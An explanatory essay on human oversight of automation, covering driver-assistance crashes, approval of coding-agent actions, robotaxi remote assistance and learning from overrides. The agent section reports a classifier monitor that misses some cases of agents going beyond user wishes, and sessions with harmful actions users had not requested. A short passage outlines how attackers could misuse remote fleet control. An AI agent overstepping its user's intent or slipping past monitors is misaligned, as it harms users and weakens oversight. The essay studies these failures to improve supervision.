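In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer tick around a dial for two hours and report the rare times it jumped two steps. Their performance dropped within the first half hour. Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for rare events vigilance, and people need it to supervise a machine that almost always works.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decay, so the operator is least prepared when it matters most. Automation takes over the easy, ordinary work that gives people practice and leaves them the rare hard cases.

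Improving an autonomous system can make its human backup less reliable. Suppose a driver covers 15,000 kilometres a year. If the system needs an override every 50 kilometres, the driver gets about 300 chances to practise each year and soon learns to keep watching. If a better system needs one every 50,000 kilometres, the driver may go more than three years without intervening. The better system may still be much safer overall, but its driver may respond more slowly than the first one's.

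A driver who trusts the car too much sees no need to watch the road, which is a separate problem from being too tired to watch it. Breaks can help with tiredness, but they won't correct a false belief about what the car can do. Mitchell and colleagues argue that both problems also affect people who supervise AI agents, which produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Their recommendations include rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue and making the software slow the user down at important moments. Their position paper does not test whether these measures improve overrides.

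### From Tempe to hands-free driving

The standard example of a supervisor who stopped watching is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself at night, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for automated driving.

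The operator had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. The operator's job was to watch, but the company had given one person a long, dull task without checking that anyone could stay attentive throughout.

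Drivers now do a similar job in their own cars. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (March 2026) describes two crashes from early 2024 that involved BlueCruise, a level 2 system from Ford that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph (about 115 km/h), killing three people in total. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

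In San Antonio, Texas, the driver was paying attention to the car's infotainment screen. A camera checked where the driver was looking, but a brief glance at the road reset its distraction timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly without setting off the alert. In Philadelphia, the driver was speeding, impaired by alcohol or drugs, and probably using a phone. The camera system there could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at something held in front of it, so it would have classified a driver looking at a phone in the right position as attentive.

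The NTSB found that over-reliance on the automation played a part in both crashes, and that the situations were probably beyond what the cars' collision-avoidance systems could handle, which left the driver as the only protection. Drivers who were watching the road could react in time, though not always safely. In San Antonio, the driver of the car ahead had swerved into another lane moments earlier and avoided the same obstacle. In Philadelphia, the driver of the car ahead also missed the stopped vehicles, but then lost control and hit the barriers.

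The design made the drivers' task harder than necessary. According to an NTSB news release (2026), drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking while using the hands-free mode and set cruise control up to 20 mph above the speed limit. Higher speed leaves less time to prevent a crash, and switching off emergency braking removes the backup for a driver who doesn't react. The board asked for better driver monitoring and limits on both settings, which seems more promising than another reminder to pay attention.

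More recent cases are harder to judge. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe federal filings that list Tesla's driver assistance as engaged in three more fatal crashes in the United States. The public versions are redacted, and the fact that a system was engaged does not establish that it made a mistake or that the driver had time to correct one. The NTSB also found that federal rules do not require level 2 systems to record data in a crash, so the official count probably misses some crashes.

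An override can also cause a crash. In June 2026 a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but investigators found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, as Condon (2026) reports in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*. The car followed the driver's input, as most rules on control arbitration would require. Condon also describes a federal investigation into crashes where the same software failed to alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility. Those drivers would have needed to notice for themselves that visibility had become too poor for the software.

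### Approving what an AI agent does

Users of software agents rarely have to react within a few seconds, so their record tests attention more directly. The largest published experiment comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. The company makes Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code used to ask permission for many of its actions by default. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced most of those requests with "auto mode", in which a separate AI model checks risky actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) sets out the evidence for the change.

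The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect.

The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands the check missed, or about 5%. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, so adding a person to the automated check would have raised the share stopped by less than one percentage point.

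Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Fatigue or habit probably explains the testers' decline. But unless the timing of the commands was random, some of the decline may be because people who click quickly get through more prompts and so were more likely to see a dangerous command late.

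Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone proves little, because most of the commands are harmless and approving them is correct, but it is worrying when considered alongside the experiment. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single permission requests. A plan arrives before the work starts and is written in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they wanted. The gap suggests that people examine plans more closely, but does not prove it, because plans may also be wrong, or not to the user's taste, more often than single commands are.

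Many users had already turned off some or all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the permission checks, and nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands through automatically. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

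The main result calls for caution, partly because the company was justifying a change to its own product that lets the agent work longer without interruption. The testers were also not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. A programmer with three years of work in a folder may well read a deletion command more closely. Nobody told the testers to look for danger, so the experiment measured ordinary clicking rather than careful review.

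The automated check isn't perfect either. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. The post warns that auto mode is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. That advice still makes sense, but a company that follows it should find out whether its reviewers are careful.

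Still, these caveats can't account for the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would let more than half through.

Experienced users seem to supervise agents by stepping in when the work goes wrong instead of checking each step. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that newer users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Supervising this way is plausibly a better use of attention, but people may interrupt for many reasons, and the figures do not show how many interruptions prevented harm or how many harmful actions went unnoticed.

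### When people catch the machine's mistakes

People sometimes override machines well. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect see a computer-generated risk score before deciding whether to open an investigation. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when going against it required a supervisor's approval.

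The staff may have done better than the testers for several reasons. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history, so they could form a view without the score. They had more than a few seconds to decide, each decision concerned a particular child, and deciding was their job rather than an interruption to it. The study observed real decisions, so it can't separate these explanations, and disagreeing with a wrong score doesn't guarantee the right decision about a child. But the study does show that people don't simply accept whatever a computer tells them.

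People also override systems that are right, often enough to matter. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people trusted a system too little, or themselves too much, and overrode accurate results. A high override rate is therefore no better a sign of good supervision than a low one.

Sterz and colleagues propose that supervisors reduce risk only if they have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the right intentions. This argument is philosophical, not empirical, but it helps identify why supervision fails. The driver in San Antonio had working brakes and presumably no wish to crash, but lacked knowledge of the road ahead. Control over one's actions includes the ability to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone watching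 over a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, so hiring someone more conscientious wouldn't solve the problem.

Designers can probably help people most by giving them a source of information that doesn't depend on the machine. Drivers could brake for vehicles missing from their cars' data because they could see them through the windscreen, whereas someone approving a command often has only the agent's own text to go on. Practice also helps, as the faster second takeovers in simulators suggest, and so does giving people only a few decisions, each worth thinking about. When harm is a second or two away, or the same request comes up fifty times in an afternoon, an automatic safeguard should be the main protection, with the person as an addition.

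If the payroll agent that was about to pay 900 people from last month's hours asks for approval before every payment, the manager will probably be approving by reflex long before she reaches the last one. It would do better to ask once, before paying anyone, and show her which month the hours came from and the new total next to last month's. She can check both against what she already knows. A simple rule could also block payment from the wrong month's hours even if she approves it.

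## Overriding a vehicle with nobody at the wheel

Several people share the job of overriding a driverless taxi. A passenger can ask it to stop, company staff can help it from a distance, and police officers or firefighters can have it moved or, in some cars, drive it away. Each has only some of a driver's abilities. The passenger can see the road but has no pedals, and the staff can influence the car but see only what its sensors pick up.

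### The passenger

Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, passengers may summon a car and enter a destination, but they have no role in monitoring or driving it. Waymo's riders can press a button to have the car pull over, and the car then chooses where to stop. This is sensible because a passenger who feels sick may not have noticed a cyclist alongside. However, stopping this way can take much longer than with a brake pedal, especially on a freeway.

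Passengers may also notice trouble that the software has missed. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires driverless taxis to have a two-way link through which staff can help passengers if a failure or other danger arises. If that link fails, passengers depend on the car to stop by itself.

### Advice from a distance

Most of the human help that driverless cars get is remote assistance, in which a person advises the car without steering it. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use it. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give information or advice, and that a truck acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

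Waymo's letter describes the usual sequence. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle it might drive around, and sends a request. The system assigns the request to an agent with the right training, who reviews the scene and answers. The car uses or rejects the answer, and the agent returns to the pool. The car keeps driving itself while the request is open, and according to Waymo it resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.

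Agents work from camera feeds and sensor data, according to Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends the practice. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, they also see the car's planned next move, so they can object to it without having to guess it from what they see of the street.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way signal delay of about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. The whole exchange, including the agent's thinking time, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Markey also asked for the worst case, which Waymo did not give. The slow cases matter more than the average, as they do with drivers' takeover times.

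If the connection fails, Waymo's cars are supposed to keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. If nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's trucks, the truck does something similar, such as leaving the freeway. Neither company relies on remote staff to prevent a collision, which is the right choice given the delays.

The staff can only suggest that a car move, but California requires that they be able to bring it to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. The reasoning behind this difference is the same as for brakes that apply the harder of two commands. A mistaken stop can still block an ambulance, however.

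Remote assistance also depends on the car recognising that it needs help. A driver can brake for a hazard that the software has missed, but a driverless car that confidently misreads a scene sends no request. Waymo's agents do not watch particular cars for problems. This spares them long periods of monitoring, which people do badly, but it also leaves no independent observer to notice the car's mistakes.

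### Driving from a distance

California defines a remote driver as someone who performs at least part of the driving in real time, for example by steering or braking. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. According to Tesla's letter, staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

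The low limit makes sense because of the delay. Suppose a signal takes a quarter of a second each way. At 65 mph, the car travels about 15 metres between recording a scene on its camera and receiving a command based on it, even if the remote driver reacts instantly. At 10 mph, it travels about 2 metres. If the connection drops at that speed, the car can stop in another 2.5 metres with moderate braking.

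Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has built a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. By February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Changing Lanes reports that some Chinese companies, including Baidu's Apollo Go, use remote driving.

### Police, firefighters and closed areas

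Since 1 July 2026, California has also given emergency services a way to override driverless cars. The statute, as published by FindLaw, requires companies to answer a dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds. An official beside the car must be able to reach a staff member just as quickly through the car's voice link. The staff member must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it.

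These limits apply only to reaching a person, and clearing the road can take additional time. The police officer who moved a Waymo taxi away from a shooting needed nearly a minute to do so after getting into the front seat, even with staff talking to him.

If a car has manual controls that someone at the scene can use, the company must give police and firefighters access to them and train them in their use. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel, so an officer has to work through the company's remote staff. If the connection is down, the car has to move by itself or wait for a tow truck. The voice link is important even when the controls work, because remote staff may know only that the car has stopped, and the officer can tell them which lane the ambulance needs.

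The law also allows emergency officials to close an area to a whole fleet. An official sends the company a location, such as an address or a junction, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The official sets how long the closure lasts and can extend it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that companies whose cars violate the closure may face permit restrictions or suspension.

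This is the most useful of the new powers, because a fire chief doesn't have to deal with cars one by one. But the two-minute limit covers only the time the company takes to send its direction. A taxi at 40 km/h travels about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so it may reach the fire before it gets the message. A car that has lost its connection may never get it. Cities also have to prepare in advance, because companies have 30 business days to tell an official how to send these messages.

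The statute requires companies to monitor every car's status continuously, and the person who answers the emergency line must have "situational awareness" of all of them. That is hard to reconcile with a system in which agents look at a car only when it sends a request. A map of locations and fault warnings might satisfy the rule, but it wouldn't show a firefighter waving at a car.

### When many cars need help at once

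Unlike a driver in the car, remote staff serve a whole fleet. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. About half of the agents worked in the Philippines. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that no other company in Senator Markey's inquiry used overseas staff.

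Sharing agents among cars works well as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose each request occupies an agent for 30 seconds, so 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute. If each of the 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, 50 arrive every minute and keep about 25 agents busy, so hardly any car has to wait.

Now suppose the traffic lights fail in a district with 1,000 of these cars, and each car needs a confirmation after every four minutes of driving. With no queue, a car would drive for four minutes, wait half a minute for its answer and drive on, and together the cars would send about 222 requests a minute. The agents can answer only 140, so a queue forms. It stops growing once so many cars are standing still that the rest send no more than 140 requests a minute. The average wait is then:

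wait = number of cars / requests answered per minute − driving time between requests

This gives 1,000/140 − 4, or about 3.1 minutes at each stop. About 440 cars are stopped at any moment, before counting requests from the rest of the fleet.

| Situation | Requests per minute with no queue | Requests the agents can answer | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 agents, a request every 4 minutes | 222 | 140 | 3.1 minutes |
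| 140 agents, a request every 4 minutes | 222 | 280 | about 0.5 minutes |
| 70 agents, a request every 8 minutes | 118 | 140 | about 0.5 minutes |

Halving the number of requests works about as well as doubling the staff, and a company can do it in advance by making its cars better at handling dark traffic signals. Extra staff are harder to find at short notice because California allows agents to answer only the types of request they are trained for.

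Unlike an office agent waiting at an approval prompt, a car waiting at a junction holds up everyone behind it.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many of its traffic lights. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

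Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, describes much the same mechanism as the queueing example. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation first. With so many lights out, these requests surged and created a backlog, and in some cases the slow answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

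Waymo emphasises that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. That is good evidence that they could often handle such junctions, but not of how many cars got stuck or for how long. Waymo also doesn't say how many requests came in, how many staff were on duty or how long the waits were, so its account supports the example's mechanism but not its figures.

An analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, a problem the example leaves out. An agent may give the second car in a line a good answer that it can't use until the first car moves. To clear the jam, someone has to see the whole street and decide which car should go first, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately.

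As the power cut continued and officials urged people to stay off the streets, Waymo overrode its whole fleet. It paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This should lead to fewer requests, which makes it a better remedy than extra staff alone.

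But that remedy is specific to power cuts. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could also damage the mobile network, block roads and leave no safe place to park. A company could rehearse for this on a test site by cutting off remote help to part of its fleet and counting how many cars block the way.

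### Regulators in 2026

On 8 July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, told developers of driverless vehicles to stop them from interfering with emergency services. Popa (2026), in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, reports that the agency had found a "clear pattern" of these vehicles getting in the way of ambulances and fire crews, driving into emergency scenes, and missing warning signs such as flares, traffic cones and flashing lights. The agency wanted solutions by the end of the month but specified no penalties.

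In most of the failures on that list, the car didn't recognise something, and remote assistance doesn't help much with that. A car that doesn't recognise a flare has no reason to request help with it. Closing an area works better because a person has already identified the danger, although someone at the scene has to find time to report it.

In September, cities were still complaining about driverless cars at emergency scenes. NACTO, an association of city transport departments, says in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) that emergency crews have been unable to move the cars away quickly. It asked NHTSA to address this in its guidance and to set out what it expects of remote assistance. NACTO also sees benefits in driverless cars, for example for people with visual disabilities, so its complaint is about how companies run them.

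California's DMV went further and, from 11 November, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and that another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280.

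Waymo replied that the incidents at the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries. That is relevant, but under the state's rules an "imminent hazard" does not require an injury. It exists when a severe injury is substantially likely unless the regulator acts before finishing its investigation. Cars that repeatedly drive into places where people are working on foot plausibly meet that test.

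The freeway ban applies to both Waymo's commercial service and its driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will last until the company corrects the problems. Waymo also stopped using freeways elsewhere. It had been driving on them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). This was the company's second freeway halt of the year.

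A regulator can also override autonomous vehicles by barring them from the road. This is far too slow to protect anyone from a particular car, but it doesn't depend on the car requesting help or on an agent or passenger noticing a problem in time.

### Whether advice is driving

Waymo's best argument is its crash record. Its letter to Markey reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo has an interest in a favorable comparison, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss. Remote staff were on duty during those miles, so if their advice often led to serious crashes, the record should be worse.

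Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that all robotaxis in effect have remote drivers, and should be judged on whether the car and its remote help are safe together. That is the right test, and the crash record partly meets it because it covers both the car and the remote help. But the record contains little about days when help is slow to arrive, and it doesn't count an ambulance held up behind a stationary taxi. Waymo's figures therefore don't contradict the complaints of cities and emergency crews. California's new rules require companies to report immobilised vehicles, which should make those delays easier to measure.

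Waymo's distinction between advising and driving is sound for steering. An agent who suggests a path through a wall does no harm if the car detects the wall and rejects the path. But the car can't check all advice this way. It often requests help because it can't determine a fact with confidence, and then it may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

Describing a remote assistant's job as "advice" is accurate but understates the risk. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave incorrect information, according to techyes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026), which reproduces a news report. The assistant never touched the controls, but the incorrect information may have caused the car to pass the bus, and a child stepping off would have been in as much danger as if a person had driven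 past.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how common such errors are. Markey asked for details of every crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Waymo declined, calling the details confidential, and the letters from Aurora, Tesla and Zoox list no cases. Zoox pointed out that its federal crash reports, whose descriptions it leaves public, would mention any role its remote staff had played. However, crash reports don't cover near misses.

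Senator Markey's office found that none of the seven companies would disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo says the figure would reveal its engineering progress to competitors and does not matter for judging its cars. The first reason may be true, but the second is unconvincing, because a regulator needs to know how often cars request help to estimate what happens when they all do so on the same evening. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate, and companies could at least give the agency these figures in confidence.

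### The security cost

Every remote override is also a way in for an attacker. Someone who breaks into a car and misuses its brake pedal controls only that car, but someone who gains control of a company's remote system might stop hundreds at once. Stopping a large fleet in traffic could block roads across a city even if no cars crashed.

Giving remote staff more control over a vehicle also gives more control to an intruder who breaks into their system. Aurora's trucks accept no remote steering, braking or acceleration. Tesla allows direct control but caps the speed. Waymo's cars can reject a path that looks unsafe, which limits the harm from both hostile and mistaken instructions. This protection is weakest for stop commands, which would be of little use to the police if the car could reject them.

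The companies describe fairly standard defences, including encrypted connections, physical security keys for staff and accounts limited to the tools each person is trained to use. California requires companies to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for resisting false control commands. But an attacker could make many cars pull over just by blocking the connection, so the cars have to be able to pull over without obstructing the road.

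California lets officials use any commonly available means to send a message closing an area to driverless cars, which helps a small fire department that has no special equipment. It also makes it easier for an impostor to send one, and the company has little time to check the sender because it must direct its cars within two minutes. Companies and emergency services should therefore agree on a way to confirm the sender, and rehearse it, before the first fire.

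## What an override reveals about what the user wants

A fire official who closes a street to driverless cars sends the company a message with the location, but most overrides come without one. The log shows only that someone pressed a pedal or a button, so anyone who wants to learn from the override has to infer the reason.

### Six reasons for rejecting one alert

Herrmann gives the example of factory software that predicts when machines will fail. Suppose it warns the plant operator to replace a pump because the pressure fluctuates too much, and she rejects the warning. She could have any of these reasons:

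- The software is wrong, because a sensor is faulty and the pressure is steady.
- She prefers another way of working, and would rather run pumps for longer than pay for early replacements.
- She knows something the software doesn't, such as that a mechanic fitted a new valve this morning.
- Her goal has changed, because the factory is about to close this production line.
- She is testing the software. In Herrmann's version, she may have a spare pump ready and want to see whether the prediction comes true.
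- She is mistaken, and the pump fails on Friday.

These overrides produce identical log entries but call for different responses. A faulty sensor needs repair. A preference for running pumps longer justifies a higher alarm threshold, perhaps for every pump she looks after. The new valve matters only for this pump. If the line is about to close, the software needs a different goal. A test is no reason to change anything, and if the override was a mistake, raising the threshold would make the next failure more likely.

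Developers of software agents often start by assuming that the machine was at fault. In *Wink*, Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of runs of a coding agent at Meta that programmers had marked with a "Dislike" button. They sorted the faults into three classes: the agent strayed from its instructions, got stuck in a loop or kept using its tools incorrectly. A language model then found at least one such fault in 29% of about 43,000 ordinary runs.

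These categories don't cover programmers who changed their minds or were wrong, so the figures can't show how often that happened. But the team also ran a 15-day live test in which a second program looked for these faults and gave the agent hints. Programmers whose agent received hints intervened significantly less often, so the agent's errors presumably prompt at least some interventions normally.

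### An override as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a general way to calculate what an override reveals. It treats the override as a choice among options, including doing nothing. Interpreting the choice requires knowing which options the person had and what the machine would have done under each.

With a stop button, the person can press it or leave it alone. If she presses it, the robot stays where it is. If she doesn't, it completes the motion it had planned. The press is therefore evidence that she prefers a stationary robot to the planned motion. (Jeon and colleagues take this case from the off-switch game, a model of a machine that a person can turn off.)

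The next assumption is that people usually, but not always, choose the option that scores higher under their own reward function *r*:

P(choice | *r*) = exp(*β* × *r*(choice)) / sum of exp(*β* × *r*(option)) over all options

The number *β* describes how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose a driver values braking one point more than not braking. She brakes 50% of the time if *β* is 0, 73% if it is 1 and 95% if it is 3. Jeon and colleagues show that this formula fits a person who settles for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one, and that it otherwise assumes as little as possible about that person.

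The program doesn't know *r*. It starts with a set of candidate reward functions, gives each a probability, and updates these by Bayes' rule after every choice it observes:

P(*r* | choice) = P(choice | *r*) × P(*r*) / P(choice)

Candidates under which the choice was likely gain probability, and the others lose it.

The result depends heavily on the list of options, which the program usually has to guess. Suppose a driver wants her car to keep more distance all the time but has never found the setting for it, so she brakes instead. If the program treats the setting as an option she rejected, it will infer that she wanted to slow down only this once.

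When the list of options is right, the ones a person passed over are informative too. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a grid with patches of lava, and a user who could either switch it off or correct its path. In one layout every possible correction led through lava, so the sensible choice was to switch the robot off. A program that took the rejected corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the switch-off. In another layout the sensible choice was to correct the path, and the user's decision not to switch the robot off was evidence that reaching the goal mattered.

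When the simulated user picked the type of intervention at random, the program did worse with this extra inference than if it had ignored the choice, because it treated the choice as evidence of what the user wanted. The same could easily happen in a car, since drivers in a hurry may use whichever control is quickest.

### A cautious driver or a relaxed one

Suppose a car's software estimates whether its driver is cautious or relaxed about close approaches to other road users. A cautious driver brakes in 30% of these approaches and a relaxed driver in 5%. The software has no evidence yet about which type is driving, so it starts by giving each a probability of 50%.

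The driver brakes once. A cautious driver is six times as likely to do this as a relaxed one (0.30 / 0.05), so the odds that the driver is cautious go from 1:1 to 6:1 and the probability rises to 86%.

She doesn't brake in any of the next ten close approaches. A cautious driver would not brake in 70% of such approaches and a relaxed driver would not in 95%, so each one multiplies the odds of "cautious" by 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74. Ten of them multiply the odds by 0.047, which lowers the odds from 6 to 0.28 and the probability of "cautious" to 22%. In this example, it takes about six uneventful approaches to cancel out one override.

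All of this assumes the driver was watching. If she watches only half the time, both braking rates halve, to 15% and 2.5%. One override still multiplies the odds by six, because she must have been watching when she braked. But an approach without braking now lowers the odds less, multiplying them by 0.87, because she may not have seen it.

| What the software has recorded | Driver always watches | Driver watches half the time |
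|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% cautious | 50% cautious |
| One override | 86% | 86% |
| One override, then ten approaches without one | 22% | 60% |

The same record leads to opposite conclusions about the driver depending on whether she was watching, because the absence of an override is evidence only if she was. If she was looking at her phone during all ten approaches, the figure should stay at 86%. A camera that tracks her gaze would help, though imperfectly. If the software had data showing for certain that she watched exactly five of the ten, the figure should be 57%.

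Real software would have to estimate the braking rates from many drivers and include more than two types of driver. If she braked because a child in the back seat felt sick, neither type explains it, but Bayes' rule still divides 100% of the probability between the two. The calculation can therefore give one type a high probability even when the true reason isn't among the options.

### Pushing a robot arm

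Robot arms have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance. A compliant arm gives way while someone pushes it and then returns to its planned path, so the person has to keep pushing until the task is over. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) treated the push as information about what the person wants.

Their example is a robot that carries a coffee mug too high above a table, where a fall would break it. The robot scores each possible path on a few features, such as the mug's height and speed. Each feature has a weight, and the robot follows the path with the best total. When someone pushes the arm down, the program bends the rest of the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. It takes the bent path as an estimate of what the person had in mind, and adjusts each weight:

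new weight = old weight + *α* × (feature total on the bent path − feature total on the planned path)

Here *α* sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose height adds up to 8 along the planned path and 5 along the bent one. If *α* is 0.1, the weight on height falls by 0.3. The robot now favors lower paths when it plans the rest of its route, so the person can let go.

The program keeps only its single best estimate of the weights, because applying Bayes' rule to every possible combination would take too long while the arm is moving. As a result, it doesn't track how uncertain that estimate is. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, found in simulations that this shortcut performed almost as well as a fuller calculation done afterwards.

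Ten people from the Berkeley university community, all with technical backgrounds, tried the learning robot and an ordinary compliant one. In each of three tasks, the arm carried a cup incorrectly, by tilting it, lifting it too high or moving it over a laptop. With the learning robot, people pushed for less time and with less force, and the cup's path came closer to the desired one. On a seven-point scale of how well the robot understood what they wanted, the ordinary robot averaged 1.7 and the learning robot 5.1.

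However, participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. One told Bajcsy and colleagues that after a hard push the robot would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode". This is a drawback because people may need to override it again, and to do that they have to anticipate what it will do next.

The robot's job was also easier in the study than it would be in a real kitchen. The researchers chose the objective and showed participants the path to aim for, so the robot had to infer a known objective rather than a person's own, possibly vague, preference. They had also told the robot which two features mattered in each task.

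With more features, a push can teach the robot something the person didn't intend. Someone who pushes the mug down may tilt it by accident. If tilt adds up to 0 on the planned path and 2 on the bent one, the rule raises the weight on tilt by 0.2, and the robot starts to favour tilting the mug, which could spill the coffee. Losey and colleagues therefore tried changing only one weight at a time, for the feature that the person most likely meant to correct. Their simplified version chooses roughly the feature that changed most, which here is height. With this method, a person who wants the mug both lower and slower has to correct height and speed at different moments.

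Because the robot learns weights instead of a fixed path, a correction can carry over to new situations. If someone pushes the arm closer to one table, it will also move closer to a second table further along. This saves the person a second push if they prefer low paths in general, but it is a mistake if only the first table was safe to approach. Bajcsy and colleagues left open when a robot should apply what it has learned to a new task.

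### What programmers object to

Users of software agents can explain themselves in words, which should make their overrides easier to interpret. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to make their logs public. In sessions with Claude Code, which made up about 69% of the data, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%. Strictly speaking, only the interruptions are overrides, because the pushback came after the agent had finished its turn.

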